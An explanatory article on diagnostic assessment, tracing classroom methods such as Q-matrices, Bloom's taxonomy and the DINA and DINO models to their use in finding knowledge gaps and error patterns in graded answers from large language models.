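# Diagnostic Assessment of Large Language Models: Finding Knowledge Gaps and Error Patterns from Graded Questions

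## Diagnostic assessment in schools and its use on language models

Diagnostic assessment is testing meant to show what learners haven't mastered and what kinds of mistakes they make, rather than to rank them. Teachers and psychometricians (specialists in measuring ability and knowledge) developed it for schoolchildren, and much of the classic work concerns arithmetic. Since 2023, researchers have applied its methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text and answer questions in text.

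A made-up example shows why a teacher might want more than a test score. Ana and Ben take an arithmetic test of ten questions, which psychometricians call items. Items 1 to 6 involve only whole numbers, and items 7 to 10 involve fractions. In the table, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
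| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A table like this, with one row per test-taker and one column per item, is called a response matrix. Ana and Ben have the same total score, 60% correct, but Ana missed all four fractions items and no others, while Ben missed items of both kinds. Four mistakes can fall on ten items in 210 ways, and only one puts all four on fractions, so Ana's pattern is unlikely to be bad luck. She probably needs to learn fractions. Ben's mistakes do not point to a particular topic. He may have been careless, or he may only partly understand all the material. A teacher who sees only their total scores cannot tell that they need different help.

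Much of standard test theory summarises each person's performance in a single score. Classical test theory, which dates from 1904, uses the sum of a person's answers and ignores the individual answers, as the National Academies' *Contributions of Measurement and Statistical Modeling to Assessment* (2001) explains. The later item response theory predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, but in its usual form it places everyone on a single scale. Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka* (2003), a profile of one of the founders of diagnostic testing, describes two students who both scored 500 on the verbal part of the SAT, the American university entrance test. Joe had trouble combining material from two passages and following complex grammar, while Nancy had trouble applying background knowledge and understanding a text as a whole. Nancy's report advised her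 to practise summarising the main idea.

### Deficits and errors

Bejar (1982), in *Educational Diagnostic Assessment*, a review for the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), distinguished three approaches to diagnosis. Deficit assessment identifies the areas where a pupil's knowledge is thin or missing. Error analysis examines the kinds of errors the pupil makes. The third approach, still new at the time, combined methods from cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. BUGGY, a testing program that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton introduced in 1978, fits this third approach. It used a network of the mental steps in adding and subtracting whole numbers to work out which misconception a pupil held.

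Bejar concluded that powerful diagnostic tests might require new statistical models and practically required a computer. He also doubted that fixed lists of content categories suited step-by-step testing, where one answer may determine the next question.

An example with one pupil shows how finding a deficit differs from analysing an error. In *Diagnostic Assessments in Mathematics to Support Instructional Decision Making*, Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff (2009) present an invented score report for Zachary, a seventh-grader who gets 12 of 25 items right. The report sorts the items by skill: 2 of 2 in long division, 1 of 3 in dividing fractions, 0 of 1 in subtracting them. This is deficit assessment, and it doesn't show what Zachary does wrong when he divides fractions. For error analysis, a teacher has to read his working. He might choose the wrong operation, get a multiplication fact wrong,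 or follow a faulty procedure, such as correctly turning the second fraction upside down but then cross-multiplying as if the problem were an equation.

Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff also distinguish slips, which are random errors, from bugs, which are persistent misconceptions. A teacher can rarely tell from one wrong answer whether it is a slip or a bug.

### Items, skills and the Q-matrix

The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors, and a test writer can choose each one to reveal a particular mistake. For ½ + ⅓, 2/5 will attract pupils who add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Webb, Herman and Cabello (1985) built a whole test this way in *Diagnosing Students' Errors from Their Response Selections in Language Arts*, with options that each pointed to a specific misconception about pronouns.

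A skill, which psychometricians also call an "attribute", is a named piece of knowledge or ability that an item may require. To find the skills behind an item, an analyst solves it and writes down the steps. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (2000), work through the sum 2½ + 4²⁄₄. The pupil turns both mixed numbers into improper fractions (5/2 and 18/4), rewrites 5/2 as 10/4, adds to get 28/4, and reduces that to 7. They count four skills: adding whole numbers, multiplying them, dividing them, and converting mixed numbers. They also order the skills by which ones depend on others. Turning 4²⁄₄ into 18/4 requires both multiplication and addition, so a pupil who lacks either should fail at conversion too.

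With several items and several skills, the analyst records the result in a Q-matrix, a table of zeros and ones stating which skills each item requires. Liu, Xu and Ying (2013), in *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, give about the smallest useful example:

| Item | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 + 3) × 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that a pupil answers an item correctly exactly when they have every skill in its row. A pupil who can only add gets the first item right and fails the other two. A pupil who can only multiply gets only the second right. Both score one out of three, but they can be told apart by which item they answered correctly. A mastery profile lists the skills that a test-taker has and lacks. With two skills, there are four possible profiles: neither skill, addition alone, multiplication alone, or both.

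The choice of items affects which skill gaps a test can reveal. If the test left out 2 + 3, a pupil who can only add would fail every item, just as a pupil who can do neither would. Liu and colleagues therefore call a Q-matrix complete when every skill has at least one item that requires only that skill. Pupils also fail items they have the skills for and guess correctly on items they don't. To account for this, a cognitive diagnosis model, the statistical model that infers mastery profiles from a response matrix and a Q-matrix, includes a probability of slipping and a probability of guessing for each item.

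According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), experts have historically filled in the zeros and ones of Q-matrices by hand, using their own judgement or pupils' accounts of how they solved the items, and this work has been a bigger obstacle to wide use of the models than the statistics. There is also no single correct list of skills for a topic. For subtracting fractions, *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) uses four: basic subtraction over a common denominator, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing from the whole number. Another expert could split basic subtraction into two skills, and the same answers would then produce a different profile.

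### Bloom's taxonomy

A coarser but much better known way of describing items is to sort them by the kind of knowledge and thinking they require. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share test items so that writing yearly examinations would take less work. From 1949 a group of specialists met to work out common categories, which they published in 1956. A revision appeared in 2001. Krathwohl, who co-wrote it, explains in his 2002 overview, *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, that it classifies a learning objective twice, by its noun (what the pupil should know) and by its verb (what the pupil should do with it).

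The noun belongs to one of four types of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers terms and details. Conceptual knowledge covers how these elements are related in classifications, principles and theories. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, including when a method applies. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own. The verb belongs to one of six cognitive processes, which the next table illustrates with invented tasks on fractions.

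| Process | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieve knowledge from long-term memory | State what a denominator is |
| Understand | Determine the meaning of a message | Explain why ½ equals 2/4 |
| Apply | Carry out a procedure in a given situation | Work out ¾ + ⅔ |
| Analyse | Break material into parts and relate them | Pick out the relevant numbers in a word problem |
| Evaluate | Judge by criteria and standards | Check another pupil's solution |
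| Create | Put elements together into something new | Write a word problem whose answer is ¾ |

The four types of knowledge and six cognitive processes form a grid of 24 cells. In one of Krathwohl's history examples, remembering the parts of the Sugar Act belongs under "remember" and "factual". Explaining what the British Parliament's acts meant for different groups of colonists belongs under "understand" and "conceptual". When educators used the original 1956 taxonomy to sort real objectives and test items, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall. That version treated each simpler category as a prerequisite for the next. The revision keeps a rough order of complexity but lets the categories overlap, so explaining something can be harder than carrying out a routine calculation.

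A cell of the grid is much less specific than a row of a Q-matrix. "Apply procedural knowledge" describes both adding fractions and balancing a chemical equation, and a pupil may be able to do one but not the other. Gierl and colleagues see it as an advantage of skill-based diagnosis that test makers must name and order the particular skills.

### From response patterns to cognitive diagnosis models

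Kikumi Tatsuoka's work began with the wrong rules that pupils use in arithmetic. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) studied sums with positive and negative numbers. One of their examples is a pupil who answers −5 + 6 = 11, 7 + (−9) = 16 and −3 + (−4) = 7. The researchers treated each answer as the outcome of two decisions: which operation to apply to the absolute values, and which sign to give the result. With three options for the operation and six for the sign, there are 18 possible rules. The first answer fits three of them. In all three, the pupil adds the absolute values, then uses the sign of the number with the larger absolute value, the sign of the second number, or always a plus. The second answer also fits three addition rules, which use the sign of the number with the smaller absolute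 value, the sign of the first number, or always a plus. Only "add, and always write plus" fits both answers, and it also predicts the third.

The same wrong rule gives the correct answer to 6 + 4. Tatsuoka and her co-authors called such answers "false corrects". In some cases they would have had to regrade as many as 27 of the 64 items on a test from right to wrong.

Pupils do not always stick to one rule, and Tatsuoka's next method, the rule-space model of 1983, allowed for that. It gives each pupil an ability estimate and an index of how unusual their answers are for someone of that ability. If fractions are the harder items, Ana's answers are ordinary, because she failed the four hardest. Ben's would be unusual, because he missed easy items and got hard ones right. Pupils tend to form clusters when the two numbers are plotted, and the analyst looks for the combination of mastered and missing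 skills that best explains each cluster.

In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory, which describes a learner by a knowledge state, the set of items or concepts they have mastered. It does not use a Q-matrix. The cognitive diagnosis models now in common use include DINA (2001), DINO (2006) and G-DINA (2011), which differ mainly in their assumptions about how skills combine to produce an answer.

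Psychologists meanwhile pressed for tests based on a theory of how people solve problems. *Why Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment?* (Leighton and Gierl, 2007), the opening chapter of a book that brought the two lines of work together, traces this demand to two 1989 handbook chapters. In one, Samuel Messick linked the mental processes behind answers to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Leighton and Gierl object that many tests reflect their designers' expectations of how pupils reason, without evidence of how pupils actually reason. They described the field as still in its infancy, and *Cognitive Diagnostic Models (CDMs)* (Doran, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023) found the models still rare in operational testing.

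### Choosing the next lesson

In a classroom, a diagnosis helps the teacher decide what to teach next. Doran and colleagues give the example of a test of four skills on which one pupil has mastered all but skill C and another has mastered only skill D. The first needs a lesson on C, and the second needs lessons on A, B and C. The kind of error matters as well. A pupil who slipped may need no new teaching, while one with a persistent misconception needs remedial work on the idea behind the procedure. *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model*, an ETS report of 1992, set out to validate rule-space diagnoses through the remedial teaching they led to.

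James Popham argued in *Diagnosing the Diagnostic Test* (2009), an ASCD column for teachers, that a real diagnostic test shows teachers what they must fix and leaves them to decide how. He found few tests on the market that met this standard. Some had only one item for each skill, and others described what they measured too vaguely for teachers to plan lessons from the results.

### Testing a language model

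Evaluators use a script to test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with an answer key. For each item, the script sends the model a text prompt, which normally contains an instruction, the question and any answer options. Some evaluators add a few solved examples or tell the model to reason step by step. The script then searches the model's response for the final answer, such as the letter C, compares it with the key and records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

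Open questions take more work to grade. The script can compare a final number, or run the model's code to see if it behaves correctly. For an essay or a proof, a person or a second language model may grade the answer using a marking guide. Developers publish the average of the grades as the benchmark score. An evaluator who keeps the separate grades for several models has a response matrix, with models in place of Ana and Ben.

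Shared rules for evaluating language models are recent. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, covers how to run evaluations but leaves how to interpret the results out of its scope. Diagnosis would be part of that interpretation, and several things that teachers take for granted about a pupil do not hold for a model.

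Tests for pupils and tests for models differ in how many items they can include. The mathematics tests that Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff discuss last between one and six minutes, so a test that covers a year's work has few items per skill. This lowers reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pupils rather than noise. Ketterlin-Geller and Yovanoff cite simulations in which splitting a test with a reliability of 0.85 into five subscores reduces the reliability of each to 0.53, and splitting it into fifteen reduces it to 0.27. A model does not tire, so an evaluator can give it thousands of items, with dozens for each skill if someone has written them.

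A model's answers also vary in ways that a pupil's do not. Most models pick each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Rewording the question or reordering the options can also change the result. An evaluator can measure the variation between runs by asking the same item fifty times in fresh conversations, whereas a pupil would remember the first time. In February 2026 NIST published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and illustrated them with 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Variation also makes diagnosis harder, because a model that fails under one wording and succeeds under another does not clearly have or lack the skill.

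Language models also have no known curriculum. A teacher knows what the class has covered, in what order and by what method, and a test maker draws the items from that. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text, most of which they do not disclose and which is not ordered from easy to hard. A test item may have been in that text, so a right answer could be recall. The order in which pupils learn skills, such as addition before fractions, may not hold for a model. Even among schoolchildren, Tatsuoka and colleagues found that the types of error differed considerably between groups who had learned signed numbers by different methods, and they doubted that one universal map of the mental steps could account for all of them. A catalogue of classroom errors is therefore at best a first guess about the errors of a language model.

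## Sorting graded answers by subject and type of thinking

The simplest way to diagnose a language model is to label each question by category, sort the graded answers by label and compare the percentage of correct answers in each category, which requires no statistical model. *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), by four researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used this method and borrowed the term "educational diagnostic assessment" from education. The paper compared scores first, then combined deficit assessment with error analysis.

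### The exercises and the scores

Zhang and colleagues took their items from MoocRadar, a collection of exercises from XuetangX, one of the largest Chinese platforms for online courses. *MoocRadar* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a first version with 2,513 exercises, and the project's web page, *MOOC Radar* (Knowledge Engineering Group, Tsinghua University), gives a later total of 9,384. Zhang and colleagues selected 8,453 of them, though their breakdown by category adds up to 8,430.

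Two annotators assigned each exercise to one of Bloom's six cognitive processes, using lists of typical verbs as a guide. If they differed by one level, Yu and colleagues kept the higher one, so "understand" probably contains some exercises that one annotator classed as recall. A third expert settled larger disagreements. The annotators' consistency averaged 0.738 across courses. The categories are very uneven in size. In the selection that Zhang and colleagues used, 4,066 exercises fall under "understand" and only 342 under "evaluate", while 110 concern metacognitive knowledge. They dropped "create" because so few exercises belonged there.

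They tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3.5), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model had to give an answer and then an explanation, without seeing any solved examples. In a second run, the prompt also included the two passages from the course's lecture subtitles that best matched the question in a keyword search. A right answer earned one point. On questions with two or more correct options, a model that failed to pick all of them got half a point. For comparison, the researchers averaged the scores of students on the platform.

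| | All | STEM | Social science | Humanities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.436 | 0.418 | 0.461 | 0.483 | 0.421 |
| ChatGPT | 0.506 | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| GPT-4 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.732 | 0.684 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4 with course text | 0.687 | 0.629 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.733 |
| Students | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.791 |

GPT-4 scored lowest in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), but the students beat it by only one point there. Its weakness in social science appears only in comparison with the students, who beat it by 19 points. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the models did relatively badly in social science and the humanities, which depend mostly on language, and relatively well in STEM. The course text closed 9 of the 17 points between GPT-4 and the students in the humanities but only 3 of the 19 in social science, so much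 of the humanities gap was probably information that GPT-4 lacked or failed to recall.

The student average is only a rough comparison for the models. Students did exercises from the courses they had enrolled in, while each model answered questions from every course. Yu and colleagues had also removed students who got everything right from the records, because they might have cheated. If Zhang and colleagues used those records, the students' true average was higher than 0.746.

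### The weak middle of the taxonomy

To study deficits, the researchers arranged the four types of knowledge and the five remaining cognitive processes in a grid and calculated each model's accuracy in all 20 cells. Models did worst in the middle of the grid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applying knowledge, such as solving a mathematical problem or making a deduction from a chemical theorem, gives models more chances to make mistakes, and that skill with language helps them analyse and evaluate.

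The students also did worst in the middle, so the result is weak evidence of a deficit specific to language models. The exercises there may be harder, or they may differ in subject or format. A cell full of calculations will draw mostly on STEM courses, and a cell with many true-or-false items is easier to answer by guessing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subjects and question types are unevenly distributed, but they did not separate the effects of these from the effect of the type of thinking.

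### Moving the right answer

The researchers also checked how much the scores depended on the order of the options. In the single-choice items, they moved the correct option to the first position, then to the last.

| | Original order | Right answer first | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.405 | 0.576 | 0.362 |
| ChatGPT | 0.489 | 0.440 | 0.412 |
| GPT-4 | 0.635 | 0.727 | 0.520 |

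GPT-4 scored almost 21 points lower with the worst placement than with the best, so at least a fifth of the items must have gone from right to wrong with no change in content. The drop is more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and the students on the whole test. ChatGPT's score varied least, though oddly it was lower both times than in the original order.

In one of the study's cases, GPT-4 switched its answer when the options were reordered. The item asked whether, under uniform acceleration, velocity always lies along the same line as acceleration. The correct answer is no, as a ball thrown sideways shows. When "No" was option A, GPT-4 chose it and explained that the two directions can differ, though its example, uniform circular motion, was a mistake because the acceleration there keeps changing direction. When "Yes" was option A, it chose "Yes" and explained that the two are aligned. In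 another case, ChatGPT chose Latin as the origin of the word "logic" when Greek was the last option, while noting in its explanation that the Latin word came from Greek. It answered correctly when the researchers moved Greek up one place, and again when they removed the options.

An evaluator who saw only the first version would have recorded a gap in ChatGPT's knowledge of word origins. If a difference between cells of the grid is smaller than the effect of shuffling the options, it may likewise be due to the order of the options.

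### The Likeness score

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know if a model's strengths and weaknesses were distributed like the students', whatever its overall level. Their measure, Likeness, takes three steps. First, write the model's accuracy in each of the 20 cells as a list, x₁ to x₂₀. Second, write the students' accuracies in the same order, y₁ to y₂₀. Third, compute the Pearson correlation between the lists:

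r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists. The result is 1 if the model's accuracies rise and fall in exact proportion to the students', about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Likeness does not measure how much a model knows. If students score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 in three cells, a model that scores 0.45, 0.30 and 0.40 has a Likeness of 1, even though it scores half as high as the students in every cell. A second model that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 is about twice as accurate as the first, but its Likeness is −0.65 because it does best where students do worst.

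GPT-3.5 scored 0.262, ChatGPT 0.396 and GPT-4 0.474. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the knowledge of more advanced models is structured more like people's, and suggested that training models to follow human wishes might be a cause.

The numbers are too unreliable for that. Every cell has equal weight, however few exercises it holds. The five metacognitive cells make up a quarter of the data points but contain only 110 exercises, 1.3% of the total. Some cells typically hold a single exercise, so a model's accuracy there is usually 0 or 1, and one lucky guess can noticeably change the correlation. Even if all cells were equally reliable, 20 points would give an imprecise estimate of the correlation. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.76 for GPT-4 and −0.20 to 0.63 for GPT-3.5.

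Three models are also too few to establish a trend, since three unrelated numbers will be in rising order one time in six by chance. These three models came from the same company and differed in many ways, so the researchers could not separate the effect of training on human preferences from the effect of greater accuracy.

Even a firm correlation would not explain why the two patterns are similar. If one cell contains mostly true-or-false items and another mostly multiple-answer items, everyone will do better in the first, which will raise Likeness regardless of how knowledge is organised. Cell averages also hide which items a test-taker missed, just as total scores hid the difference between Ana and Ben. To find out whether a model acquires knowledge in a human order, researchers have to check whether it fails an advanced item when it fails the simpler ones it builds on. Later studies did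 this with prerequisite tests.

### Grading the explanations

For the error analysis, human annotators graded every answer and explanation. They were familiar with this kind of exercise and could consult the correct answers and online sources.

GPT-4's explanations were right about as often as its answers on true-or-false items (0.751 against 0.746) and single-choice items (0.643 against 0.635). On multiple-answer items, its explanations were right less often than its answers (0.555 against 0.663), and ChatGPT's gap was wider (0.298 against 0.496). Zhang and colleagues point out that a multiple-answer item requires a separate judgement on every option, so a model can pick some of the correct ones for a bad reason. They also suspect that the order of the task contributed, because the models had to answer first and an explanation written to fit a wrong answer is likely to be wrong as well.

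The marking scheme may account for part of the gap. Answers could earn half a point, but the researchers mention no half points for explanations. Suppose GPT-4 had answered 55.5% of the multiple-answer items completely and another 21.6% partly. Its answer score would be 0.555 + 0.108 = 0.663, the reported figure, even if every complete answer came with a correct explanation and every partial answer with a faulty one. Without separate counts of complete and partial answers, the scores don't show how many right answers GPT-4 reached by wrong reasoning.

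Single-choice items give cleaner evidence because they have no half points. With the options in their original order, GPT-4 chose the right answer on 63.5% of the items and also explained it correctly on 63.2%. When the correct option came last, those shares fell to 52.0% and 47.3%, so about one right answer in eleven had a faulty explanation. Course text raised GPT-4's accuracy on single-choice answers from 63.5% to 66.7% but lowered the accuracy of its explanations from 64.3% to 60.5%.

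In another case, ChatGPT was asked whether an argument contained a formal error, but it responded to the argument's content instead of its form. The argument had two premises, that ostriches can fly if every bird can and that an ostrich is a bird, and it concluded that ostriches can fly. ChatGPT said that the argument contained a formal error because ostriches are flightless. When the argument used sparrows instead, ChatGPT found no formal error.

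### Recognising the level of a question

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *K-12EduBench*, used Bloom's categories differently, by asking models to name the cognitive level of a question, as a teacher would when choosing one for a lesson. They collected 3,259 Chinese school exam questions in nine subjects, had two experts label the level of each, and tested 23 models. On a scale where neighbouring levels are one step apart, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was off by 0.81 steps on average, compared with 1.65 for random guessing and 0.77 for three first-year university students who labelled 90 questions. The paper does not report how accurately the models answered questions at each level.

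Models often classified questions by their wording. They tended to label a question "evaluate" when it asked which statement was incorrect, though it only required applying a rule. They could also miss an analytical step by labelling a counting problem "apply" because a formula solves it, when the hard part was setting the problem up.

How well a model named levels had little to do with how well it answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first at naming levels but 18th in subject knowledge, which Ye and colleagues estimated with item response theory. DeepSeek-R1 came second for the quality of its solutions but 21st at naming levels. The benchmark's score for each subject gives equal weight to naming levels, solution quality and subject knowledge. On that score, DeepSeek-R1 ranks first of 23 models in mathematics and 14th in geography. The lower rank does not show that it knows little geography,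 because part of the score is for naming levels and each score is relative to those of the other models in the same subject.

### Do the labels predict what models find hard?

For a category label to help in diagnosis, items under one label should be harder or easier for models in some consistent way. The most direct test comes from Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*. They took recommended practices from a book on teaching, the American dietary guidelines and a guide to stroke recovery, and had a language model write short scenes in which someone fails to follow one of them. Each scene became four multiple-choice items. "Remember" asks which practice the person neglected, "understand" which one explains the problem, "apply" what to do next time, and "analyse" which practice fits best compared with the others.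 The subject matter stays the same from level to level, which MoocRadar cannot offer. Averaging their results over the eight models they tested gives:

| | Remember | Understand | Apply | Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Diet | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Caregiving | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The level did matter, but its effect varied by field. "Analyse" was the easiest level in teaching and caregiving and one of the two hardest in diet. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not follow the stepwise hierarchy expected of human learners. A simpler explanation may be the question format, which changed with every level. The options in the "analyse" items list advantages and disadvantages of each practice, so they contain more text and perhaps more clues.

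Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *EduEval*, a steady decline in scores as tasks grow more complex. They gave 14 models more than 11,000 Chinese school questions, sorted into memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics. Their tables show the decline for only some models. On the school exam items, GPT-4o averaged 76% for memory, 65% for application and 66% for reasoning. The top model, Spark-X1 from the Chinese company iFlytek, averaged 90%, 91% and 91%. Its overall application score is lower because it includes a different kind of task, in which models classify pieces of classroom talk using a scheme drawn up by educators. No model scored above 29% on that task. A model can fail it because it doesn't know how the educators distinguished their categories, so a low score is weak evidence of how well it can apply school mathematics.

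Smaller studies disagree as well. In *Assessing LLMs for Front-end Software Architecture Knowledge* (2025), a model scored 100% on analysing and creating but 83% on remembering, over 43 questions. *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on knowledge, analysis and application questions. No model showed a significant difference between question types in Chinese, and only GPT-3.5 did in English (p = 0.037), which is unremarkable across about ten tests. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite BloomAPR, a program-repair benchmark on which systems built on language models did well at memorisation but struggled at higher levels.

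One likely reason for the disagreement is that a label describes how the test writer expects a pupil to reach the answer. If a model's training text included a worked solution, the model can answer an "apply" item from memory. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) therefore applies the levels to the reasoning that models write out before they answer, rather than to the questions. Even for pupils, the levels are only a rough order of difficulty, as Krathwohl acknowledges in his account of the revised taxonomy.

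The labels are also unreliable, especially when language models assign them. In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (2025), the best language models matched the human label on 72 to 73% of 600 sentences, while a much simpler program trained on such sentences reached 94%. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) reports that systematic testing of how well language models assign these labels across several datasets is still limited.

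There is little evidence on the upper levels. *From Remembering to Metacognition* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) sorts popular benchmarks by both of Bloom's dimensions and finds that most concentrate on remembering and understanding. New benchmarks are filling this gap in particular fields. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a medical benchmark with three levels, and *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) adapts the levels to industrial knowledge.

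### Sorting by curriculum

A school curriculum offers another set of labels, which teachers can act on directly. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,228 questions written for the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow. The questions cover 12 areas each for middle school and high school, and are divided into recall, conceptual understanding and applied reasoning. Several small models that a school could run on its own computers were highly accurate across areas and question types, and larger models did not consistently do better.

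Differences in scores between types of thinking may come from the marking, because recall answers were either right or wrong, whereas conceptual and applied answers could earn half marks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the questions, and three other models checked that each one matched its standard, but a former science teacher brought in by Schroeder and colleagues found the match imperfect. A low score in one area could therefore reflect questions that test something else.

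### The 2023 results and current models

The 2023 scores come from models that are now several generations old, so GPT-4's 0.657 is not an estimate of what a leading model would get today. The weakness in the middle of the taxonomy also looks temporary, since Spark-X1 did as well on applied exam items as on recall. None of the later teams reran the MoocRadar exercises or the option-order test on newer models, so we don't know whether a current model would still lose 20 points when the right answer moves from first place to last. The Likeness score becomes less useful as models improve. When a model gets nearly everything right in every cell, the differences between cells reflect only a few stray errors, and for a model with a perfect score the formula divides by zero.

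## How skill mastery is estimated from right and wrong answers

An average for each category is easy to interpret only if every question depends on a single skill. Suppose ten questions on a benchmark require algebra, and six of them also require geometry. Model X has mastered algebra but can't do geometry, so it gets four of the ten right. Model Y can do geometry but makes algebra mistakes on six of the questions, so it also gets four right. Both have an algebra average of 40%, although only Y makes algebra mistakes.

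Cognitive diagnosis models can handle mixed items like these. The evaluator calculates how probable the observed answers would be under each possible mastery profile, then favours the profiles that make them most probable.

### The DINA model

The best-known of these models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a test-taker needs every skill in the item's row of the Q-matrix. A test-taker who has them all passes with probability c, and anyone else passes with probability g, the guess. The slip is 1 − c. Lacking one required skill is as bad as lacking all of them, and skills that the item doesn't require make no difference. In symbols:

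P(right answer) = c^η × g^(1−η)

Here η is 1 if the test-taker has every required skill and 0 otherwise.

Take a test of three items. Item 1 requires skill A, item 2 requires skill B, and item 3 requires both. A language model gets item 1 right and the other two wrong. Before seeing the answers, the evaluator considers the four profiles equally likely. Let c = 0.9 and g = 0.2 for every item. DINA treats the answers as independent once the profile is fixed, so the evaluator can multiply their probabilities:

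| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.18 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.79 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| Both skills | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.729. Two of the profiles include A, so the probability that the language model has mastered A is (0.576 + 0.009) / 0.729 = 0.80. For B, the probability is (0.016 + 0.009) / 0.729 = 0.03. The wrong answer on item 3 lowered the probability for A only slightly, because a test-taker without B would probably have failed that item anyway.

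Real benchmark items can be much noisier. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The averages were c = 0.53 and g = 0.15. With those values, the same three answers give:

| Profile | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Product | Share of total |
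|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.108 | 0.16 |
| A only | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.383 | 0.57 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Both skills | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.117 | 0.18 |

The total is now 0.668. The probability of A falls only slightly, to 0.500 / 0.668 = 0.75, but that of B rises from 0.03 to 0.177 / 0.668 = 0.26. Noisy items weaken a diagnosis, here mostly by weakening the evidence from wrong answers. With the cleaner items, a test-taker without B was eight times as likely to fail item 2 as one with B (0.8 against 0.1). With the noisier items the ratio is only 1.8 (0.85 against 0.47), so three or four wrong answers now provide as much evidence as one did before.

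Liu and colleagues call 0.53 a "slipping" value, although their formula defines c as the chance of passing with all the required skills. If 0.53 were the slip, c would be 0.47 and the items would be slightly noisier still. They also found more slipping on items that fewer language models solved. The name "slip" is misleading here because it suggests carelessness, whereas DINA has no separate number for difficulty, so a hard item gets a high slip.

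### When one skill can make up for another

DINA suits a long calculation in which any missing step makes the result wrong. It is less suited to a problem that a test-taker can solve in two ways. DINO makes the opposite assumption, that any one of the listed skills is enough.

The choice between DINA and DINO can reverse a diagnosis. For the same three answers, with c = 0.9 and g = 0.2, a language model that has only skill A should pass item 3 under DINO, so its chance of failing is 0.1 instead of 0.8. The product for "A only" drops from 0.576 to 0.072, and the product for "B only" drops to 0.002. The other two products stay the same. The new total is 0.211, and the probability that the language model has skill A is (0.072 + 0.009) / 0.211 = 0.38. Switching from DINA to DINO therefore changes the diagnosis from probably having skill A to probably lacking it, with the same answers and Q-matrix.

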